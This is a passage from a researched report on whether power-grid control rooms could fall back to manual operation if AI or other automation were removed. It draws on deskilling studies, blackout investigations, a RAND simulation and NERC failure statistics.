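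Roughly every two minutes during the flights, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their skills by actively following what the automation does. That is plausible, but 16 pilots are too few to confirm it, and weaker navigators may be more prone to daydreaming.

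The study also tested each pilot only once, so it doesn't show how well they navigated by radio beacon before they had computers. They may have made some of these errors all along. An older experiment, which Casner and colleagues describe, partly fills this gap. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported that they had trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills held up well, but their memory for procedures and other cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots fly constantly with a machine's help.

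### Losing track without losing skill

People can also fail to take over from a machine because they weren't following what it was doing. This form of over-reliance can affect people whose skills are intact.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. They compare this to felling trees, because the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

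A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments found that people tended to perform better with more automation while it worked, but worse when it failed and they had to do the task by hand. The analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and compared this ranking with performance. On a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means no relation, the average correlation was +0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it failed, the latter based on nine experiments.

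The harm was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the experiments that included this step, automation's correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although there were at most six such experiments. In a control room, the equivalent step is from forecasting to advising operators on what to do. GridOptions already gives such advice, although it offers several strategies rather than one.

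Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the finding applies to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and one of those four gave military staff a task outside their expertise. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), by the same researchers, reports a test in which licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, and the predicted harm to performance did not appear.

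Of these experiments, the nuclear one comes closest to the conditions of a grid control room. But Wickens and colleagues point out that the failure in it was a valve in the simulated plant, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. Each condition also had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal an effect, and the crews' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop. The experiment therefore reveals little about what happens when crews suddenly lose software they rely on, and on this evidence Wickens and colleagues are right to call the question open.

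Losing track of the grid's current state matters more in a sudden failure than in a planned removal. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A grid operator that plans to disable a tool can give its staff this time, but half an hour will not restore a skill that has faded over several years.

### Colonoscopy: one alarming result and one reassuring one

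The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four clinics in Poland that introduced AI software in late 2021. The software marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. It was on some days and off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they had become used to it.

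The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists were all experienced, averaging almost 28 years of practice.

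Other researchers soon challenged the finding. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, call the evidence contested and list objections from Ahmad and from correspondence in the journal that published the study:

- The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.
- The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.
- It covered only 19 doctors.
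- Two other measures, the number of adenomas per examination and the number of advanced ones, did not fall significantly.

The differences between the patients probably don't explain the result. The later group was slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but it included more men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found 31% lower odds of detecting an adenoma.

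The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, similar to the drop in the main result. The study was too small to rule out chance for this measure, so this result is not strong evidence against deskilling. The number of advanced adenomas found barely changed, which suggests that any extra growths the doctors missed were mostly less advanced.

Workload is harder to dismiss as an explanation. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted that the number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. Busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly, but nobody can check this without examination times. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the season or other changes over time could also have contributed.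 This was the only study in which the review found direct evidence of deskilling.

Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 28 years. The doctors may instead have become less attentive after getting used to a tool that helped them search. In that case, their performance might recover once the tool was permanently removed.

A Norwegian trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The researchers recorded how often each doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

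| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the tool, but they kept almost none of this gain after losing it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors.

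Based on the trial, a fall as large as the Polish one looks unlikely in these clinics, but a smaller one can't be ruled out. Across all 13 doctors, the confidence interval allows for a drop from about 30% to about 26%.

The Norwegian trial also differed from the Polish study in using a different product and not counting polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which the Polish doctors may have been most likely to miss. The experienced doctors in Norway found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it. Even the inexperienced doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, so it can't show what happens to people who learn with AI from their first day.

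Research on older tools also doesn't show that people always lose skills when they rely on a tool. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which pupils who used calculators got better at arithmetic and problem-solving. But they also cite a study in which the spatial memory of habitual satellite navigation users declined more steeply over three years. The effect may depend largely on whether people keep doing the underlying thinking while they use the tool.

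### What grid operators say about their own skills

There is no known measurement of deskilling in a grid control room, though one may exist. The main research on the subject, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, collected opinions and did not test anyone's skill.

Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 experts in the Nordic countries. Most worked in nuclear power, and only three worked for transmission operators. Eleven of the 16 thought that more automation could turn operators into observers, and six worried about preserving skills and knowledge. Two of the three from transmission operators welcomed automation because they needed better tools for a less predictable grid.

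Most nuclear operators start as technicians in the plant and work their way up to the control room, so they know the equipment before they supervise it. Five interviewees from the nuclear industry wondered how future operators would gain this knowledge if their job became watching an IT system.

*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) builds on this interview research with a questionnaire for control-room staff at transmission operators. All of the respondents, who numbered up to 15, expected highly automated tools to become more common. 80% thought such tools would make their work more efficient, and 60% were optimistic about them.

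Their comments raise several of Bainbridge's concerns. One analyst wondered whether staff would stay practised in manual fallback procedures or forget how to work without automation. An engineer expected operators' job to become stepping in when systems fail, which would require more training for rare events. Another said that people working with automation learn to fix bugs and understand algorithms, and doubted that operators wanted to learn this.

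Another analyst said that staff double-check everything, and wished they could calculate once and trust the process. That is a reasonable wish for people with too much to do. But if Casner and colleagues are right that active checking preserves skill, a control room that stops double-checking to save time may also deprive its staff of their most regular practice.

For now, some operators are getting more practice because wind and solar power have made the grid more volatile. An interviewee from the hydropower industry told Svensson that the work had shifted from monitoring to action. In contrast, automation leaves airline pilots with long quiet periods. Grid operators' extra practice may not last, because Nordic transmission operators are automating the activation of one type of balancing reserve, which they used to do mainly by telephone. Anyone who joins afterwards will have few chances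 to learn how to do it by hand.

According to Koster, TenneT's programme for the control room of the future aims to improve operators' abilities over time rather than deskill them, with the operator and the system learning from each other. TenneT's published evaluation of GridOptions doesn't show whether the programme is achieving this, because it did not test how well operators plan without the tool. Some operators already knew which switches to operate, but this is to be expected because they learned the job before the tool arrived.

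### Which grid tasks resemble the ones researchers tested?

The most encouraging finding about pilots is that they kept their hand-eye skills, but grid operators hardly need those skills. Operators read displays, run studies, make telephone calls and send commands. Their work is more like navigation and fault-finding, which the pilots did badly.

The pilots' task of working out which of several conflicting readings was wrong closely matches one that grid operators face. The pilots had to compare instruments, and about a third failed to do so when the altimeter lagged. In a control room, state estimation already does much of this comparison, so operators may be out of practice at it whether or not they use AI.

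Keeping track of the network's state through a shift is like navigating without a flight computer, since both involve knowing the current situation and what should happen next. The TenneT operator found the cause of the overload by comparing forecasts with live measurements. If AI made that comparison every day, operators would probably become slower at doing it themselves.

Choosing a remedy for an overload is less like the tested tasks, because the pilots had to act quickly and without advice, while the TenneT operator had time to run three studies and a colleague to carry out the switching. The operator would still have that time and help if GridOptions were removed. GridOptions plans a day ahead, so operators still handle unexpected overloads themselves and stay in practice. A tool that also handled everyday overloads would leave operators only the rare, difficult ones, as Bainbridge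 described.

Swissgrid's Optimizer is more worrying. It took over the choice of control energy more than a year and a half ago, and checking its results is the only regular practice the operators are known to get. The airline pilots were in a similar position with their flight computers. If the result of the four-month experiment from 1971 applies here, some of the operators' skill may already have faded. Swissgrid could test this by having a few operators solve past imbalances by hand and comparing their choices with those that operators made before 2025.

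The colonoscopy studies are harder to apply because they tested how well doctors spot small shapes in a moving image, and few control-room tasks are like that. Searching inspection photographs for damaged equipment is a closer match, but that is maintenance work. The Norwegian trial is more useful to grid operators as a model of how to measure deskilling. It tested the same people before, during and after they used a tool, and a grid operator could do the same in a simulator before a new system goes into service.

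Deskilling is hardly a concern for some grid tasks. In load-frequency control, for example, operators have no everyday manual skill to lose, because even a fully trained operator could not match the controller's speed.

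## Could the grid itself still be run by hand?

Like load-frequency control, other parts of running a grid can become impossible to do by hand, even for well-trained staff. A grid operator that trusts software to correct problems can load its lines more heavily, connect more small power plants and put off building new lines. These decisions remain in place when the software is gone, and retraining staff doesn't reverse them.

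The evidence for this comes mainly from conventional automation, engineering plans, simulations and two blackouts. The dependence on automation began before AI, but AI could deepen it.

### Two lines and two minutes

The N-1 rule requires spare capacity on each line, which costs money all year even though faults are rare. Corrective action, also called curative action, is cheaper. The grid operator lets a line exceed its continuous limit after a fault, then brings the flow back under the limit within minutes.

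This works because metal takes time to heat up. *InnoSys 2030* (Lukaschik, 2022) distinguishes a line's permanent limit, the load it can carry indefinitely, from a higher temporary limit. A line that stays above its permanent limit for too long sags and may touch a tree. According to *Real-time Curative Actions for Power Systems via Online Feedback Optimization* (Ortmann, Hotz and colleagues, 2022), European rules allow a temporary overload if the grid operator has prepared the correction in advance.

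Suppose two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 MW continuously, or 1,200 MW for two minutes. Without automatic correction, the pair can carry only 1,000 MW, because if one line fails, the other must carry all the power until the first is repaired. Automatic correction raises the limit to 1,200 MW, because software can cut the flow by 200 MW within two minutes of a fault, for example by reducing generation at the sending end and discharging a battery at the receiving end.

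Disabling the software therefore costs 200 MW of transfer. Suppose that the lines are full for 3,000 hours a year, and that replacing the missing power with more expensive local generation costs 60 euros per MWh. The annual cost is

200 MW × 3,000 h × €60/MWh = €36 million

So staff can still run the pair by hand, but with less power on the lines and at a higher cost.

The example is invented, but its price of 60 euros per MWh is cautious. RTE (2025) puts French redispatch in 2024 at nearly 2 million MWh for about 150 million euros, or roughly 75 euros per MWh. It expects 8 million MWh for about 500 million euros in 2035, or around 63 euros per MWh. Lindner (2026) reports in *Curative N-1 Security Restoration of Transmission Systems* that Germany spent 2.9 billion euros on 30.3 million MWh in 2024, or about 96 euros per MWh. That price would raise the cost in the example to 57 million euros.

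The cost of disabling the software can also rise even if the software doesn't change. If new wind farms at the sending end fill the lines for 5,000 hours a year, the cost is 60 million euros instead of 36 million. Spending more only helps if the receiving end has spare power stations. If that region needs all 1,200 MW and its own plants can add only 150 MW, manual operation leaves it 50 MW short, and some customers have to use less or lose supply.

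Not all of this loss is lock-in. A grid operator that had never installed the software would also be limited to 1,000 MW, so disabling it partly means giving up a benefit. Lock-in comes from decisions the operator made while using the software. It may have cancelled a third line or let a local power station close because the software made them unnecessary, and it would take years to build the line or replace the station.

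### Why a planned removal is safer than a failure

Before disabling the software, a grid operator can reduce the flow to 1,000 MW. A hidden software failure is more dangerous because, while the pair carries 1,200 MW, each line carries only 600 MW and nothing looks wrong. If one line then fails, control-room operators have two minutes to notice that the software hasn't made the correction, decide what to do and do it.

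Swiss control-room operators had much longer to act in September 2003 and still couldn't prevent a blackout. Ortmann and colleagues describe how a line carrying power towards Italy tripped at 3:01 after an electrical discharge to a tree. This pushed another line to 110% of its capacity. The operators could not reconnect the first line because the voltages at its two ends were 42 degrees out of step, and a protection system blocked reconnection above 30. They tried other measures, but at 3:25 the overloaded line sagged into a tree and disconnected. The remaining lines overloaded immediately, and Italy had the largest blackout in its history.

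Manual correction can work when the remedy is simple and someone has rehearsed it. But setting a margin that relies on people acting within two minutes would be reckless, so a grid operator that removes automatic correction has to lower the flow before any fault occurs.

### How much Germany would lose by going back

German grid operators want to use corrective action more widely. Amprion (2022), one of the country's four transmission operators, reported that a joint research project found coordinated corrective measures would allow higher loading and reduce redispatch. Large batteries called grid boosters would provide some of the fast response. Energy-Storage.news' *Regulator in Germany approves TSO Amprion's decentralised grid booster BESS* mentions 200 MW of them for TenneT's German network and 250 MW for TransnetBW, the operator in the south-west.

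TransnetBW's battery already affects planning. *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell*, a project sheet from Germany's grid development plan (Netzentwicklungsplan), lists it in the "start grid", the projects that planners take as given when they decide what else to build. The sheet gives 2026 as the planned start of operation. If planners leave out a line because they expect the battery to be there, returning to manual operation later will cost more.

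Lindner's simulations suggest that this dependence could be limited to a few places. They compared ways of managing congestion on a test network with 123 branches (lines and transformers). Corrective action reduced the need for redispatch before a fault, but only slightly when the plan also had to make the grid secure against a second fault. It barely changed the network's normal loading, raising the median from 17.3% to 17.8%, and only 16 branches ever exceeded their continuous limit after a fault.

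On a grid like this, an operator could give up automatic correction almost everywhere and lose little, but would lose a lot by giving it up at a few bottlenecks. The test network is small and lightly loaded, though, and a busier one could have more bottlenecks.

### The lines France didn't build

Wind and solar farms rarely produce at full power, so lines built for their maximum output would be partly unused most of the time. For about five years, RTE has therefore built less network than full output would require, or built it later. When the lines fill up, it orders the farms to produce less (curtailment) and compensates them.

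RTE estimates that this approach made room for 18,000 MW of generation between 2021 and 2024 without further investment, according to the *Rapport Indicateurs smartgrids 2025* (2025) from CRE, the French energy regulator. The approach avoided about 1.8 billion euros of construction, while curtailment cost about 15 million euros a year.

Automatic controllers called NAZA increasingly do the curtailing. There were three at the end of 2022 and 15 at the end of 2024, and CRE has set a schedule for 50 more by the end of 2028. Each manages an area of about ten substations and reacts within seconds (Parisot, 2025, *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*). The controllers are conventional automation and use model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the next actions from a mathematical model of the area.

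If RTE had to disable these controllers, its staff could use forecasts to curtail farms in advance. They would need a safety margin for forecast errors, so the farms would lose more output than they do now. RTE could also build the missing lines, but not quickly. It says France has built nothing since the 1990s on the scale of its wider plan to reinforce the network.

RTE expects to need construction as well as software. Its preferred plan for 2035 involves 4 to 8 million MWh of redispatch a year, compared with 35 to 40 million if it did not reinforce the main network. This plan is a middle course, and RTE warns that it will work only if staff have the technical means to manage the flows. How much of the network a country builds today therefore affects how well people could run it without software in 2035.

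### More devices than anyone can telephone

Suppose staff have to make the 200 MW correction in the two-line example by telephone, at one minute per call. If a single large power station can provide it, one call is enough. If it has to come from solar parks that can each cut 5 MW, they need 40 calls, which take 40 minutes. With rooftop systems of 5 kW each, they need 40,000 calls, which would take one person almost four weeks without a break.

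Ortmann and colleagues expect this problem to grow as small plants replace large ones. Control-room operators currently choose corrective actions from experience or from a library of cases calculated in advance. As wind and sunshine change the flows more often, operators will have to update their plans more often and involve more devices each time.

The same researchers tested an automatic alternative on a simulated grid with ten generators. They disconnected a line and used a controller to bring the voltages at the line's two ends close enough together to reconnect it. The controller took new measurements every five seconds and adjusted the power and voltage settings of all ten generators. After a few rounds, the line could be reconnected. People coordinating by telephone probably couldn't make so many adjustments at that pace.

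Some engineers think manual control of distribution networks is already out of reach. Jan Etzel, head of grid operation at the German utility Stadtwerk am See, told NS Energy that power flows are now too multidimensional for people to oversee, let alone control. He was describing a project to develop AI controllers, which were still prototypes, so this is an advocate's view and not a measurement. But the article also cites projections of large growth in Germany, to 35 million electric vehicles by 2045 and more than 400,000 MW of solar capacity.

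Grid operators cannot control many small devices, with or without software. In France, solar capacity on the low-voltage network of Enedis, the main distribution operator, rose from 5,500 MW in 2021 to 11,500 MW in 2024. Most of these solar installations lack the equipment a grid operator needs to curtail them remotely. CRE reports that some areas no longer had enough controllable generation to relieve congestion. Enedis plans to put a new tool in all its regional control rooms in the first half of 2027, partly to help staff identify which devices could solve a given problem.

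Staff could direct thousands of devices without AI. To relieve an overload, they could use simpler software to tell every solar park in an area to cut its output by the same percentage. This would be quick and easy to understand, but it would waste energy by also curtailing parks that weren't contributing to the overload. A grid operator that removes an AI system from this kind of work therefore needs simple group commands as a fallback, and devices that can receive them.

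### Twenty-four seconds in Spain

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power because the voltage rose too high. ENTSO-E, the European association of transmission operators, gives the sequence in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). At 12:32:57, generators producing 355 MW near Granada disconnected. A further 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16 and 928 MW one second later. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first loss, the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had also disconnected.

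Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These are coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, the part of the power flow that swings back and forth without doing useful work. In Spain, staff connect and disconnect them by hand. This helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Then the voltage rose too fast for staff to connect the rest.

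Automatic switching might not have prevented the blackout. ENTSO-E found that many wind and solar farms did not adjust to the voltage, that conventional power stations gave too little support and that some generators disconnected too early. Automatic emergency schemes cut off customers, but they could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage. The blackout is better evidence that people can't handle such a fast voltage rise than that any particular software would have.

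Some commentators blamed the blackout on a shortage of inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to changes in speed. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) reports that the expert panel concluded Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia. So bringing back older power stations for their inertia would probably not have given staff enough time to act.

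People cannot take over a task by hand if it has to be done within seconds. If an AI system doing such a task proves faulty, the grid operator needs another automatic system to replace it, such as a relay that connects a reactor whenever the voltage passes a set level. In the two-line example, a fixed rule could discharge the battery as soon as either line trips. This rule would be less flexible than an AI system, but it might preserve most of the 200 MW.

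### What happens when more of the players use AI?

A grid operator also has to deal with the software that other companies use. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) simulated a power grid in which a growing share of companies used AI. The research organisation RAND published their exploratory paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*.

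The players are companies that generate electricity and companies called load aggregators, which manage consumption for groups of customers. Each wants to increase its own payoff, but all of them lose if generation and consumption don't match. At each step, the model picks one player at random to change how much it produces or consumes. The player chooses an action *a* with a probability proportional to

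exp(T · u(a))

where u(a) is the payoff from the action and T sets how strongly the player favours the best one. Players therefore usually choose well but occasionally make a poor choice.

Tapia and colleagues gave the AI players one of four advantages at a time. The players could consider every possible action rather than only small changes, act more often, lose their communication links less often, or pick the best option more reliably. The number of AI players ranged from one generator and one aggregator to twelve of each. They ran each case 50 times, with 1,000 steps per run, and measured the combined payoff of all players.

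Only the wider choice of actions caused trouble:

- With one AI player of each kind, the combined payoff rose slowly to near its best level, which was close to zero on the model's scale.
- With three of each kind, it rose faster and stayed fairly stable.
- With six or more of each kind, it rose faster still, but more and more runs then dropped towards a much worse state, at around −4.5 million.

The drop came from rare mistakes. Suppose a player whose generator is producing 100 MW makes a poor choice. If the player can only make small changes, it might cut output to 95 MW, and the next player can easily make up the difference. An AI player that can choose any output might cut it to zero. The next player may be unable to compensate, or may make a large mistake of its own. In the simulation, players without AI kept the grid stable because their mistakes were small.

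A RAND article for general readers emphasises that operators without AI struggled to respond to unexpected moves by those with it. The paper mentions that players may be unable to offset a large swing, but it gives more weight to their role as a buffer.

The simulation does not support removing AI altogether. Without AI, when no player had the wider choice, the simulated grid was stable, with a combined payoff of about −970,000. That was far better than the worst state but well below the result with a few AI players.

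Tapia and colleagues warn that they tested one algorithm in one version of the game, and that others may behave differently. They could not fully reproduce the results of the earlier model they had adapted. Their simulation also has no overloaded lines or cascading failures, which control room operators worry about most. Because they tested the advantages separately, their main results don't show what would happen if AI players had a wider choice and also made fewer mistakes. The finding is a reason to test for this problem on realistic grids, but it doesn't establish what share of AI is safe for a grid operator to use.

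### When one grid operator reverts and its neighbours don't

RAND's model doesn't simulate control rooms or players that give up AI, so it offers only an analogy for a grid operator that is the only one to return to manual control. If the analogy holds, the whole system would become slightly more stable because it would have one fewer source of large swings. But one cautious operator might not offset the swings of many others. It would still suffer from its neighbours' mistakes, and it would have given up its own ability to make large, fast adjustments. The operator would also pay for the extra staff and wider margins, while most of the benefit went to its neighbours.

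In real grids, neighbouring operators are also linked more directly. Lindner describes a joint process that transmission operators in Central Europe are introducing to select preventive and corrective actions for the whole region. Each operator can still reject an action proposed for its own network. An operator that went back to manual control could no longer promise fast automatic actions, so the joint plan would have to do without them.

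Suppose the two lines in the example cross a border. After a fault, software on one side reduces generation while software on the other discharges a battery. If either grid operator disables its part, the correction no longer works and the limit falls to 1,000 MW for both. Producers and customers in both countries then pay the 36 million euros, although only one country had a faulty system. A neighbour whose software works well would therefore have a financial reason to oppose the removal.

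## What has happened when control-room software failed?

Grid operators regularly lose control-room software to unplanned failures. These failures test how well staff can manage without a program they normally rely on. The software in these cases is all conventional automation: alarm programs, SCADA, state estimators and automatic generation controllers. How well people cope depends largely on how soon they notice the failure and how long they must work without the software.

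### Ohio, August 2003: the alarms that stopped

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the US Midwest and Northeast and in Ontario lost power in a blackout that began in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004), which investigated for both governments, concluded that the blackout was preventable. The regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), monitored the grids of FirstEnergy and several neighbours and could warn them of trouble.

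That afternoon, each organisation lost an important program and took a long time to notice.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's state estimator stops giving usable results because it has the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrects this but forgets to switch the automatic runs back on. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops working. |
| 14:40 | MISO's staff notice that the state estimator isn't running. They restart it, but it fails again because the status of another line is wrong. |
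| 15:05 | A FirstEnergy 345-kilovolt line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:32 and 15:41 | Two more 345-kilovolt lines trip. |
| About 15:42 | FirstEnergy's control-room operators realise that their alarms aren't working. |
| 16:04 | MISO's state estimator is fully back in service. |
| 16:06 | Another major line trips, and the failures spread out of Ohio. |

Alarm software alerts staff when a line trips or a reading passes a limit. When FirstEnergy's alarm software failed, the screens stayed on, so the control room looked as it would on a quiet day. The wider collapse began 112 minutes after the alarms failed, and the operators did not know about the failure for the first 88. For most of that time, they could still have prepared calmly. According to BTW Media, the official investigation found that the power system was within its operating limits until shortly before 15:05.

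At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm for it and did not take the call as a warning. When the servers running the alarm software crashed, the system automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff. They restarted the servers but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working again.

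MISO, the coordinator, was the second line of defence, but without a state estimate it could not see that FirstEnergy's grid had stopped meeting the N-1 rule. Its state estimator recovered about two minutes before the collapse, too late to help.

Investigators found that FirstEnergy could have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. This did not require advanced software. Control-room operators know how to cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest, but FirstEnergy's operators did not realize that they needed to.

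NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American reliability body, attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations, and explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its lines, and its grid was short of voltage support before the alarms failed. By 13:13 a FirstEnergy operator was already asking for more voltage support, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*.

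But this criticism makes the case more relevant to fallback. FirstEnergy had people who could have acted and, for most of the afternoon, enough time to do so. The fallback never began because the company had no reliable way to tell them the software had stopped.

### Ukraine, December 2015: switching by hand

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. At one company, staff watched the attackers move the cursor across a screen and open breakers, but could not stop them.

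The attackers also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers again from the control room. Crews drove out and closed them by hand. Power returned to customers after one to six hours. More than two months later, the control centres were still not fully working and crews were operating breakers manually.

This is the best evidence in the power sector that people can stand in for automation for months. It was easier than it might have been elsewhere because everyone knew at once that something was wrong, the lines and transformers were intact, and the remedy was to close the breakers the attackers had opened. The companies also still had breakers that could be operated on site and crews who knew how to do it.

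The crews switched equipment on site instead of remotely, while people in the control room still decided what to switch. Losing an AI system would usually create the opposite problem. If Swissgrid disabled its Optimizer, for example, commands would still reach the power stations, but someone would have to work out which commands to send, and more field crews would not help with that.

The attack inspired a US law on simpler backup controls. FERC (2017), the US energy regulator, also cited the attack as a reason to study how companies would restore a grid without SCADA or an EMS.

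### How often does control-room software fail?

EMS failures are much more common than disasters like these. NERC collects reports of failures that last at least 30 minutes. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), companies reported 521 between October 2013 and April 2019, or more than 90 a year. A chart in NERC's *2022 MSA Conference Session1* (2022) puts the average restoration time in those years between 67 and 84 minutes.

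Later figures are similar. The median failure lasted 60 minutes in 2018 and 2019 and 62.5 minutes in 2020. From 2020 to 2024, companies reported 231 failures that lasted 77 minutes on average, according to NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025). None of the failures reported from 2018 to 2024 led to the loss of a generator, a line or any customer's supply.

A reference document in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024) sorts the 263 failures from 2019 to 2023 by what stopped working and why.

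| What stopped working | Software | Communications | Maintenance | Facilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All monitoring or all control | 31 | 49 | 39 | 21 | 140 |
| State estimation or N-1 checks | 49 | 10 | 27 | 3 | 89 |
| Links to substation equipment | 2 | 11 | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Data exchange with other control rooms | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Automatic generation control | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

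"Maintenance" covers upgrades and settings changes that went wrong, and "facilities" covers problems such as a loss of power to the building. More than half of the failures left a control room with no monitoring or no control, usually because of communications or maintenance problems. Bugs and modelling errors were the main causes of losing state estimation.

Some of the causes were trivial. In 2024, staff at one control centre were using systems that ran at another, and they lost monitoring and control when the connection failed. NERC lists an expired software licence among the reasons for failures of this kind. Another company lost monitoring and control because someone set up the time signal incorrectly when replacing a broken satellite clock.

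Weak organisation often led to the technical fault. NERC had assigned a root cause to 203 of the failures from 2018 to 2020, and it attributed 67 of them to management or organisation, such as poor planning of a change. In 2020, when many staff worked from home and some shifts moved to backup control centres, companies responded more slowly because they had not planned for working that way.

The number of reported failures fell from 88 in 2018 to 58 in 2020 and 33 in 2023, then rose to 42 in 2024. The overall decline doesn't necessarily mean that the software improved, because the reporting rules changed. Since April 2019, companies in the United States and parts of Canada have had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control, so many partial failures no longer appear in the figures. Complete losses increased until 2022, then fell to 25 in 2023 and rose to 27 in 2024.

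Faster repairs also keep failures out of the count. Many companies now have specialists on site around the clock to maintain the state estimator and the N-1 check, and they fix many problems within the 30 minutes. This improves reliability, but control-room operators spend less time working without these tools.

### Would the record look different if people couldn't cope?

NERC concludes that staff managed these failures effectively, and they probably did. But the number of harmless failures is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because a control room can lose its software for an hour without anything else going wrong on the grid.

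NERC calculates that EMSs were available 99.992% of the time from 2020 to 2024. That leaves about 42 minutes a year without some or all functions. Suppose there are 100 control rooms, and each faces ten disturbances a year in which staff need the EMS to prevent damage. Over five years this makes 5,000 disturbances. If failures strike at random, the number that coincide with one is

5,000 × 0.00008 = 0.4

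Even if staff were helpless every time, the chance of five years without any damage would be about two in three. A control room that gave up the same functions for a year would face all ten disturbances without them.

The 100 control rooms and ten disturbances are invented, and software failures and grid disturbances are not entirely independent. A storm can damage lines and computers together, and lightning caused one of the SCADA failures in 2020. That would make the two coincide more often than in the example. But staff who know that their software is down can postpone risky switching work until it comes back. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know that theirs was down, so they had no reason to be more careful.

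Past failures show that companies can usually restore an energy management system (EMS) before they need it badly. But short failures provide little evidence about whether people could do its work for long.

### When the software keeps running but gets it wrong

NERC's figures also miss many of the failures that would matter most with AI. They cover software that stops or gives results staff recognise as unacceptable, so a program that runs normally but gives plausible wrong answers may never appear in them.

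NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a case in which an automatic generation controller sent invalid instructions to power stations after a routine quarterly update to a company's grid model. The cause was an error in translating the model. The company noticed because its area control error, which control-room operators already watch and which should stay near zero, moved outside its usual range.

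Some faults have no such number. Suppose an AI tool chooses which control energy to buy and, after a change in the weather or the market, starts buying 5% more than the grid needs. The frequency stays normal, no line overloads and no alarm sounds. The only sign is a higher bill, which could have many other causes. To find the fault, someone would have to work out what a better choice would have cost.

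Advice that endangers the grid is easier to catch than advice that is safe but not the best, provided that a separate program checks it. For example, TenneT's recalculation of GridOptions' strategies would show whether a layout could survive the loss of a line, but not whether a cheaper or simpler one was available.

Companies don't always notice even ordinary software failures promptly. NERC found that staff at some Canadian regional coordinators were slow to notice a problem with their software because alarms were badly configured. If such delays can happen when a program plainly isn't working, a gradual decline in the quality of an AI tool's decisions could go unnoticed for much longer, while the tool kept getting harder to remove.

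### Rebuilding a grid by telephone

The joint FERC-NERC study examined what would happen if a blackout coincided with the loss of SCADA or the EMS. The team visited eight volunteer companies and reviewed their plans. All eight said they could still restore their grids, and the team agreed. They also expected the work to take longer and need more people.

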